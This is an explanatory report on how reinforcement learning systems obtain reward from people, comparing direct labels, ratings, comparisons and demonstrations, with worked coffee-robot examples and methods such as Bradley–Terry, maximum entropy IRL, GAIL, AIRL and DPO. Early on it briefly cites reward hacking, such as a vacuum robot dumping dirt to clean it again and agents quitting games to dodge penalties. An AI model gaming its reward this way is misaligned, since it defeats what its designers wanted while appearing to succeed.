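# Direct labels and inferred objectives as sources of reward supervision

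## What is the difference between labelling an outcome and inferring what someone wants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, or agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot, a program that recommends videos or a language model. In some tasks, the rules determine the reward. In chess, for example, it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Most tasks that people want machines to do have no such rule, so the reward has to come from people. A person can label an outcome directly, such as by marking an attempt as successful or giving an answer four out of five. Alternatively, an algorithm can infer what the person wants from their behaviour, for instance from how they perform the task, which of two attempts they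 prefer, or which videos they click on and skip.

### Rewards, returns and policies

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for every state, the policy fixes one action or a probability for each. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. For a language model, a prompt and its response make up the trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each step or outcome, and adding up those numbers gives the trajectory's return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

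R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where τ is the trajectory, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Training is a search for the policy whose trajectories have the highest return on average.

Suppose a robot has to bring its owner a cup of coffee. It can spill the coffee (trajectory A), bring it slowly (B) or bring it fast (C). The owner's reward function gives nothing until the last step, and then 0 for the spill, 1 for slow delivery and 3 for fast delivery. Without discounting, these are also the returns of the three trajectories.

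The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the robot can either walk slowly, which always works, or dash, which ends in a spill half the time. Walking returns 1 and dashing returns an average of 1.5 (half of 3), so the robot should dash. If the fast cup were worth only 1.5 to the owner, the ranking of A, B and C would be the same, but dashing would average 0.75 and the robot should walk. So a designer who learns only the order of the outcomes can end up with the wrong policy.

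### Why designers learn the reward

Writing a reward function by hand can be hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function. Simple substitutes tend to lead to what researchers call reward hacking, where an agent earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for every bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from real training runs, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

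A designer who can name everything that matters may still not know how much weight to give each thing. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how to trade one desirable thing off against another. The coffee robot's designer must likewise decide how many seconds of delay one drop on the carpet is worth, and the answer differs between households. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a household robot that must learn where its particular owners want their things put away. They write that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself.

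A person could stand in for the reward function and score everything the agent does, but this is rarely practical. Agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that training would have to wait for each answer and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model, which is a learned approximation of the reward function, generally a neural network. People supply evidence about a small sample of trajectories, the network learns to predict rewards from it, and the agent trains on the predictions. Christiano and colleagues solved their tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. However, the agent now maximises an approximation and may exploit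 its flaws. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new judgements during training prevented this.

### What people supply, and what a designer has to assume

The table lists the main forms of evidence for a reward model, with direct labels in the first four rows.

| Source | What the person does | What the system stores | What the designer must assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success label | Judges whether an attempt met the goal | The trajectory and a yes or no | The labeller's idea of success matches the goal, and all successes are equally good |
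| Rating | Scores an attempt on a stated scale | The trajectory and a number | People use the scale consistently, and equal steps on it mean equal steps in reward |
| Verifier result | Writes a test or a reference answer once; a program then checks every attempt | The trajectory and a pass or fail | Passing the check amounts to doing the task |
| Volunteered label | Gives a like or a thumbs-up, but only when inclined to | The label, or nothing | Silence has a known meaning, and people who respond resemble those who do not |
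| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts | The pair and the choice | A known rule links the chance of each choice to the difference in return |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The person's states and actions | The person was pursuing a high return, more or less competently, among options the designer can list |
| Logged behaviour | Clicks, watches, edits or asks again, for purposes of their own | The actions and their context | As for demonstrations, and the designer also knows what the action was for and what else the person could have done |

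For the coffee robot, a success label gives the spill (A) a 0 and both the slow delivery (B) and the fast one (C) a 1, so it doesn't record the owner's preference for speed. Star ratings might be 1, 2 and 5, or 1, 4 and 5, depending on what the owner takes four stars to mean. A verifier could weigh the cup on arrival and time the delivery. If the owner labels only when annoyed, the system gets a thumbs-down for the spill and no other labels. A comparison records that the owner prefers C to B. In a demonstration, the owner carries a cup from the kitchen by the quick route. A log of the owner's behaviour might record that the owner fetched the coffee in person the morning after a slow delivery.

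Ratings, rankings and demonstrations need different amounts of processing before a reward model can use them. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that collects several kinds of feedback and converts them to a common format. Users set a rating with a slider, and the reward model can learn to predict that number directly. They rank recordings by dragging them into order, and the ranking must then be translated into scores. A demonstration has no score, and one option the paper mentions is to assign it the highest possible reward.

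In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every piece of human feedback as a choice. They ask the designer to specify the set of options the person was choosing from and the robot trajectory that each option stands for. Both are clear in a comparison, because the person saw two trajectories and picked one. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, which nobody has listed. The scheme also covers an owner hitting the off switch, which it treats as the owner preferring a robot that stops where it is to one that carries on.

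Such inferences can also go wrong when the algorithm has to assume which options the person had, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If the coffee robot's owner has a bad knee and always walks slowly, an algorithm that counts the fast route among the owner's options will conclude that the owner likes coffee to arrive late. An algorithm that knows the owner could not take the fast route will not draw that conclusion from the same demonstration.

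Direct labels need assumptions too. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. An owner who is used to spills may give the slow cup a thumbs-up, but give it a thumbs-down after a week of fast deliveries, even though the owner's reward function hasn't changed. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a label as behaviour to be explained, and interpret a punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person expected over the one the robot performed.

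The difference between labelling an outcome and inferring what someone wants may be one of degree, but it is still large in practice. A designer who takes a careful labeller's scores at face value may be roughly right. A demonstration contains no scores, so the designer can't get a reward function from it without a behaviour model, which is an assumed link between what people want and what they do.

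### Where comparisons belong

Comparisons share features with both labelling and inference. As with a rating, the rater knows that somebody is asking for a judgement, looks at the outcomes and gives an answer. Kaufmann and colleagues class comparisons and ratings together as explicit feedback, which people give intentionally. They distinguish this from implicit feedback, which is a by-product of actions people take for other reasons.

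The comparison doesn't show how much better one option is. "C over B" holds whether the returns are 3 and 1 or 1.5 and 1, although the robot should dash in the first case and walk in the second. The size of the difference has to come from a behaviour model. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in return, so near-unanimous choices imply a wide gap and evenly split choices a narrow one. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings, which turn chess players' wins and losses into points. They call the reward "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", meaning that the rater never states it. The rest of this report therefore counts comparisons as inferred evidence, even though the judgement behind them is explicit.

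### Stated and revealed preferences

The case for labels assumes that people can say what they want. Economists call such reports stated preferences. The designer can ask about exactly the outcomes that matter, including ones the person could never bring about. Christiano and colleagues stress that people can recognise good behaviour they cannot demonstrate, for example in a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. However, an answer is only as good as the person's attention and self-knowledge. Metz and colleagues also note in their 2024 framework that when the desired output depends on taste, people's preferences may be inconsistent and a true reward function may not exist.

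The other approach infers what people want from what they do. An owner who hurries back from the kitchen, or pays extra for quick delivery, shows a preference through effort or money. This evidence accumulates without anyone having to interrupt them with questions. But people's actions also depend on what they believe and what is available. Someone who watches a shopper buy an orange usually cannot tell which alternatives the shopper passed over. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not behave the way they would want a machine to behave, which is a problem for machines that learn from demonstrations. Stated and revealed preferences can therefore disagree, as survey answers and clicks sometimes do.

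Both approaches assume that a person's wants fit on a single scale. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) questions this, describing preference modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into one number. A cup served quickly with a drop on the saucer and a cup served slowly without one may be hard to compare, but the reward model will rank them anyway.

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference to economics in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. He also proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that economists have largely not followed him that far. Most treat a preference as a mental state and choices as evidence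 of it. Reward inference requires only this weaker view, which allows that choices can mislead us about what someone wants.

Economists then turned the idea into statistical models. Daniel McFadden modelled single choices in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices in which each decision affects the next. Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. According to a summary on LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no visible reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by starting from the behaviour of someone who is presumably doing well and looking for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell recognised from the start that a large set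 of reward functions would fit.

Rawat and Rust argue that inferring a reward function is worth the extra work over copying a person's behaviour because the reward function still applies when circumstances change. Their example from economics is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been very high for so long that past data show almost nothing about the effects of a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute what people would do under other rates. Similarly, a robot that has copied its owner's route is stuck when somebody shuts the door, but one that has learned that its owner wants speed and no spills can look for another way round. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which used a 360-million-parameter model to infer travellers' preferences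 from 110 million trips. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The economists and the computer scientists arrived at much the same mathematics. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), both have to impose structural assumptions that link behaviour to reward, and both do so by treating people as maximisers. They differ in how they explain why a person's choices vary. Suppose the coffee robot's owner takes the slow route one day in five. In the economists' models, the owner made the best choice every time, and on those days had a reason that the observer could not see. Jeon and colleagues treat choices as only approximately rational, so on the slow days the owner may just have failed to make the best choice. The same formula can fit both explanations, and the data on the owner's walks do not settle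 which is true.

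## How does each kind of evidence become a reward function?

A reward model starts with arbitrary parameters, and training adjusts them until its outputs fit the evidence people have supplied. To measure the fit, the designer picks a loss, a number that shrinks as the fit improves. In most of the methods below, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what a person said or did. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The methods differ mainly in how they turn a reward into a probability and how much computation that takes.

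### Success labels and scores

The simplest reward model is a classifier. It reads a trajectory τ and outputs a number w(τ), and the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes that number into a probability of success, p(τ) = σ(w(τ)). With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the loss is the cross-entropy

−[y log p(τ) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(τ))]

If labellers mark eight out of ten near-identical attempts as successes, this loss is lowest at p = 0.8. The agent then trains on p as its reward. For the coffee robot in the previous section, p would be near 0 for the spill (A) and near 1 for both the slow delivery (B) and the fast one (C).

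Language models use the same loss, but the labels have to be assigned to tokens (words or pieces of words) or to reasoning steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes outcome reward models, which make a prediction at every token and are trained to match each one to the label of the finished answer. If an answer reaches the right result through a bad step, the tokens in that step are therefore still labelled correct. Process reward models address this by learning from separate labels that mark each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

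When people give scores, the obvious method is regression. The model predicts a return R̂(τ), and the loss is the squared error (R̂(τ) − y)², where y is the score. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average score for that kind of trajectory. Regression also treats a star as a unit of return, which can lead to the wrong choice even when the stars rank the outcomes correctly. The coffee robot, for example, chooses between walking, which always leads to B, and dashing, which leads to A half the time and C the other half. If the owner gives the three outcomes 1, 2 and 5 stars, walking scores 2 and dashing averages 3, so the robot dashes, which is what the owner wants. If the owner gives them 1, 4 and 5 stars, walking scores 4 and dashing still averages 3, so the robot walks, even though the owner's preferences are the same.

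A rater assigns an outcome to one of a few categories and decides where the boundaries between them lie, so a rating is not automatically a measurement of reward.

### Ratings with learned cutpoints

The ordered logit model makes those boundaries part of what the system learns. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues set it out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Each trajectory has a position on a continuous scale, here its return, and a set of cutpoints c₁ < c₂ < … divides the scale into levels. The chance of a rating at level k or below is

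P(rating ≤ k) = σ(cₖ − R̂(τ))

and the chance of exactly level k is the difference between two neighbouring values,

P(rating = k) = σ(cₖ − R̂(τ)) − σ(cₖ₋₁ − R̂(τ))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rating the person gave. Training adjusts the cutpoints and the reward model together. With only two rating levels, there is one cutpoint, and the model reduces to the success classifier.

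Suppose the coffee owner rates deliveries as bad, fine or great. Under an ordered logit model with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2, the fast cup, with a return of 3, gets "great" 73% of the time, "fine" 19% and "bad" 8%. The slow cup, with a return of 1, gets "great" 27% of the time. A stricter owner with the same returns but an upper cutpoint of 4 would call the fast cup great only 27% of the time. Squared-error regression would assign the fast cup a lower return for the stricter owner. The ordered logit model can attribute the difference to the cutpoints if it fits them separately for each owner. It estimates the spacing between outcomes from how much their ratings overlap, so it is a behaviour model even though its input is a direct label.

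*WildReward* (2026) uses this kind of loss to train a reward model without pairs, on single responses labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). At run time, the model outputs one continuous score for each response.

Some rating methods fix the boundaries between classes in advance. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) criticise an earlier loss of this type for pulling every trajectory in a class towards the midpoint between that class's boundaries, which removes differences within the class. Their method, R4, needs no boundaries. It draws one trajectory from each rating class, predicts the returns, ranks them with a smoothed sorting operation and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1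 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Raters can also add or merge classes during training, which helps because people's standards shift as the agent improves.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with noise-free ratings, their loss keeps every reward function that orders the classes correctly and rules out all others. The guarantee covers only order, which is not enough to determine whether the coffee robot should walk or dash.

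### Comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the fast delivery to the slow one is

P(C over B) = σ((R(C) − R(B))/T)

where T is a temperature that sets how noisy the choices are. At T = 1, the owner picks B over A with probability 0.73, C over B with 0.88 and C over A with 0.95. A higher temperature moves all three towards a coin flip, and a temperature near zero makes them certain.

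To learn from choices, the designer runs the formula in reverse. T is usually set to 1, and the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(R̂(winner) − R̂(loser))

Each training step raises the winner's predicted return and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the model thought that choice was less likely. If the model already predicts a return for C that is two points higher than B's, another vote for C gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the predictions. A vote for B gives a loss of 2.13 and narrows the gap. The gap settles where the predicted share of votes matches the real one, so 88 votes out of 100 for C give a gap of 2. The loss depends only on the differences between returns, so adding 10 to every return would not change it.

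The logistic curve follows from an assumption about noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard derivation, in which a person has a fixed utility for each response, adds random noise to each and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choice probabilities match Bradley–Terry exactly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from annotators who each judge consistently but have different biases. They also derive a version with Gaussian noise, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead. The choice of curve hardly matters for the coffee data, where vote shares of 0.73 and 0.88 make the gap between C and B twice the gap between B and A under Bradley–Terry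 and about 1.9 times under the Gaussian version.

In reward modelling for language models, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to score it alone. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which 130 language models were compared in more than 1.7 million pairings, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. Reward modelling works because the network predicts the score from a numerical summary of the text, so a vote on one response also affects the scores of similar ones. In the usual design, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model processes the prompt and response, and a small added layer turns its final internal state into a single number.

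Sun and colleagues also argue that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary. If the system only has to pick the best of several responses, any reward that ranks them correctly will do, so an ordinary classifier trained to tell winning responses from losing ones can replace it. This argument holds for picking from a list but not for choices under risk, such as the coffee robot's, which depend on the size of the gaps between rewards.

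Raters can supply some of that information by saying that one response is "slightly" or "significantly" better. Developers have mostly used these answers to adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a margin of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Others multiplied the loss by a weight for each level. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers have no basis in how people use the words. They apply the ordered logit model to the difference in reward and learn the cutpoints between levels from the data. Their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time and matched or beat the hand-tuned versions on several benchmarks. When the model can fit every training example, the best cutpoints and rewards can grow without limit, so the method needs a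 penalty on their size.

People can also compare more than two options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists best-of-many choices and full rankings among the forms of feedback a robot can learn from. A ranking can be modelled as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For the coffee owner, the chance of ranking C, then B, then A is 0.84 × 0.73, or about 0.62.

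### Demonstrations: from constraints to probabilities

The first methods for demonstrations had no probabilities in them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began by describing every reward function under which an observed policy would be optimal. Let a* be the action the expert takes in each state, let Pₐ be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and write the rewards of all the states as a list R. The policy is optimal if, for every alternative action a,

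(Pₐ* − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γPₐ*)⁻¹R is the discounted reward a person would collect from each state by carrying on as the expert does. So the condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes, since every action is then equally good. To choose among the survivors, the algorithm prefers rewards that make the expert's action beat the runner-up by a wide margin while keeping the rewards small. These are sensible tie-breakers, but the demonstrations do not imply them.

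This version needs the expert's whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a designer usually has only a sample of trajectories, and that Ng and Russell handled that case by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. Features are measurable properties of a state, such as speed or distance from the carpet.

Hard constraints work poorly when people's choices vary. If the coffee owner takes the fast route four days in five and the slow route on the fifth, the constraints require each route to be at least as good as the other. The only solution is that the owner is indifferent between them, which ignores the four-to-one split.

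The Boltzmann model keeps it. A person picks each trajectory with a probability that rises exponentially with its return:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)/T) / Σ exp(R(τ′)/T)

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced. At T = 1 the three terms for the coffee are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so a Boltzmann demonstrator spills the coffee about 4% of the time, brings it slowly 11% of the time and brings it fast 84% of the time. With two options, the formula is Bradley–Terry. As T approaches zero the person always does what is best, and the hard constraints return. Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential form: it is the least committal distribution for someone who settles for a choice that is, on average, within a fixed distance of the best.

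Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula from another direction. They noticed that many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that favours no trajectory beyond what the averages require. With f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory and θ for their weights, the likelihood is exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum over all trajectories. The slope of the log-likelihood turns out to be

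(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features the model predicts)

Training therefore goes round a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how often a person with those weights would visit each state.
3. Add up the features that person would encounter.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the prediction, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

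The loop ends when the two averages match. In an example with 25 coffee runs, 21 were fast (C), 3 were slow (B) and 1 was a spill (A), and each outcome has its own feature. The final weight for C is about 1.9 above the weight for B, which is about 1.1 above the weight for A. These gaps are close to the true gaps of 2 and 1.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS data from 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. When given the start and end of a new trip, a model using the learned reward predicted a route that shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route.

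They also compared it with another way of applying the Boltzmann formula, in which the person chooses an action at each junction according to the best return still available afterwards. That model got 77%, a small difference, but it has the odd flaw that a route can become less likely just because it passes more junctions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-level model splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, whereas the trajectory-level model gives each route a third.

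The trajectory formula must be changed when chance affects what happens next, because a person controls only their actions, not chance. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in 2008. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance properly by modeling the person as choosing each action based on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the field's most popular formulation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, as in the action-level model, but that value includes a bonus for leaving several good options open. In the three-route example, the bonus makes the shared road twice as likely as the other, so each route again has a probability of one third.

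### Why inference usually means planning

Step 2 takes the most computation. To calculate how likely a demonstration was under some reward function, the algorithm has to account for what else a person with that reward function might have done and how much reward each alternative would have earned. With ten possible actions at each of 50 steps, the sum Z has 10⁵⁰ terms. Working out what a reward-seeker would do is the ordinary planning problem of reinforcement learning, and it recurs every time the algorithm updates its estimate of the reward.

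Fitting a reward model to labels doesn't require planning. The cross-entropy loss for a success label is computed from one trajectory and one judgement, without considering what else the robot could have done. A comparison uses two recorded trajectories. The agent still has to learn a policy from the finished reward model, but demonstrations require planning during fitting as well.

Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation by summing over routes without listing them. They worked backwards from the destination, adding up the weight of all the ways onward from each junction, and then forwards from the start to count visits. This made a network of more than 300,000 road segments manageable, although they also restricted the sum to a smaller set of reasonably good routes. The method requires a map. A robot in a kitchen often has no exact model of what its actions will do, and its states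 are too numerous to tabulate. According to Jeon and colleagues, later methods estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories or approximate it around the demonstration.

### Telling the expert from the learner

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses the case where the only goal is a policy that behaves like the expert. It shows that maximum causal entropy inference followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does, at least when the reward function is unrestricted. An algorithm can therefore aim for that match directly, without first inferring a reward function.

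Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. A discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the expert or the learner. The learner's policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Each update takes a small step instead of solving a full planning problem. In high-dimensional simulated control tasks, GAIL beat competing imitation methods by a wide margin, but it doesn't leave a usable reward after training. As the policy improves, its pairs become harder to distinguish from the expert's. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every pair.

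Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the chance that the learner takes action a in state s, which the algorithm knows, and f is the function it has to learn. The algorithm collects trajectories from the learner, trains D to separate them from the expert's, sets the reward to log D − log(1 − D), improves the policy on that reward, and repeats. At the end D is still 0.5 everywhere, but now this can happen only if exp(f) equals the policy's probabilities. So f records how much the expert favours each action.

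That f fits the training environment but may mislead elsewhere, because it rewards the expert's particular moves. Fu and colleagues split it into a reward g(s), which depends only on the state, and a second term for how promising the next state is compared with the current one. They keep only g. When they changed the environment after training, agents trained on g still did well or nearly so, while GAIL failed. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary imitation tasks. The guarantee behind g holds only if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends on the state alone. The expert was also a trained policy, so these tests show little about how well AIRL works with human demonstrators.

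### One formula for every signal

The comparison and demonstration formulas have the same shape: the exponentiated return of what the person picked, divided by a sum over what the person could have picked. Jeon and colleagues use it for every kind of feedback, in the scheme of options and trajectories that the previous section introduced. They call this recipe reward-rational choice. If ψ(c) is the robot trajectory that option c stands for, then

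P(c) = exp(R(ψ(c))/T) / Σ exp(R(ψ(c′))/T)

where the sum runs over the options c′. The table applies the recipe to the coffee robot at T = 1.

| Signal | Options | Trajectory each option stands for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two deliveries shown | The deliveries themselves | The owner picks fast over slow with probability 0.88 |
| Demonstration | Everything the owner could have done | What the owner did, or could have done | The owner demonstrates the fast route with probability 0.84 |
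| Approval label | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up: what the robot did. Down: what the owner expected | A slow cup gets a thumbs-down with probability 0.88 if the owner expected a fast one, and 0.27 if the owner expected a spill |
| Correction | Every push the owner could give the robot's arm, including none | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point the owner pushed it to | If the available pushes lead to A, B or C, the owner pushes towards C with probability 0.84 |
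| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Press: stop here and stay. Leave: carry on | If stopping returns 0, the owner presses with probability 0.5 before a spill and 0.05 before a fast delivery |

In the last row, a press is about ten times as likely if the robot's plan was worth 0 to the owner as if it was worth 3, so the robot should conclude from a single press that the plan was probably bad.

To learn from such signals, the robot keeps a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a slow cup is worth 1 to the owner, and a fast cup is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1.5. If the owner picks fast over slow, that choice has probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.62 under the second, so the probability of the first rises from 50% to 59%. After ten such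 choices in a row, it is about 97%. Different kinds of signals combine in the same way, by multiplying their probabilities, as long as they are independent given the reward function.

The same method applies to evidence that hardly looks like feedback. If a carpet shows no wear beside a worn path, the people who live there have presumably been avoiding it, and a robot should too. Jeon and colleagues even treat a hand-written reward function as a choice. The designer picked it because it worked in the situations the designer had in mind, so the robot should trust it there and be less sure of it elsewhere.

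The designer has to guess what to put in the recipe, including the list of options. In the earlier example of the owner with a bad knee, the real options are A and B, and taking the slow route has a probability of 0.73. If the algorithm wrongly adds C to the list, that probability falls to 0.11 under the owner's true reward function, and the designer can't detect the mistake from the demonstration. An approval label also depends on what the owner expected, which the robot never observes. The temperature may differ between signals, since a person can be careful when comparing videos and clumsy when grabbing a robot's arm. When several people use the same robot, somebody has to decide whose reward function it is learning.

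Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that with a bad enough model of the human, a robot could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Their formalism is therefore most useful for making assumptions explicit. A designer who has to write down the options a person is choosing from when they press an off switch or give a thumbs-down can at least see what might be wrong with the list.

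### Skipping the reward

If the aim is a policy, a designer can sometimes leave out the reward model. The oldest way is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no planning or behaviour model. But small errors take the learner into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. Ho and Ermon note that, for this reason, cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Errors compound less in GAIL because it compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's over whole runs.

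For comparisons, the main shortcut is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the derivation in full. Language models normally train on a reward model with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The aim is to maximise

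(average reward) − β × (divergence from π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a prompt x and a response y, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model gave the three coffee outcomes equal chances and β were 1, the best policy would choose them 4%, 11% and 84% of the time, exactly like the Boltzmann demonstrator.

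Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. DPO gets rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. With y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the other, the loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

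The DPO loss is calculated from probabilities that a language model already computes. The developer trains the policy on this loss directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO still relies on a behaviour model, though. Like an ordinary reward model, it assumes that people choose according to Bradley–Terry, and any errors in that assumption carry over.

DPO's loss rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and in practice training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more. The lost probability may go to responses nobody has judged. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, so it gets no judgements on the new responses the policy produces during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, several studies have found reinforcement learning slightly ahead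 of DPO for these reasons, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple, and the choice of data matters far more than the choice between the two methods.

### When an explicit reward is worth having

A DPO-trained model can still act as a reward model, since the log-ratio in its loss gives a score for any response. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how good that score is. They trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both as an explicit reward model with a scoring layer and as an implicit one that uses the log-ratio. Both versions used the same data and loss. The explicit models were usually better at ranking responses similar to the training data, and their advantage held when the responses were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed from general chat to maths or code,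 the implicit models did as well or better.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on surface wording. An implicit score is built from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one response may not affect the score of another that means the same in different words, and can even lower it. The researchers ruled out another suspected cause, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They tested this on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where answers are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told right answers from wrong ones 99% of the time without producing a single right answer.

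So an explicit reward model has some advantage when the system scores text that nobody has judged, for example when it picks the best of many drafts or trains on its own new output. The advantage is clearer for robots whose surroundings change, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. A designer who only wants a robot arm to repeat an expert's movement in the same factory cell has little reason to infer the expert's goals.

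A designer can also check an explicit reward before training anything on it. Ziebart and colleagues could convert their taxi drivers' weights into seconds to see how heavily each type of road and turn counted. Every extra road segment on a route carried a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds, and a person can judge whether that number is plausible. A neural network's reward has no such list of weights, but a designer can still compare its scores for a spilled cup and a delivered one.

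## What could each source reveal with unlimited data?

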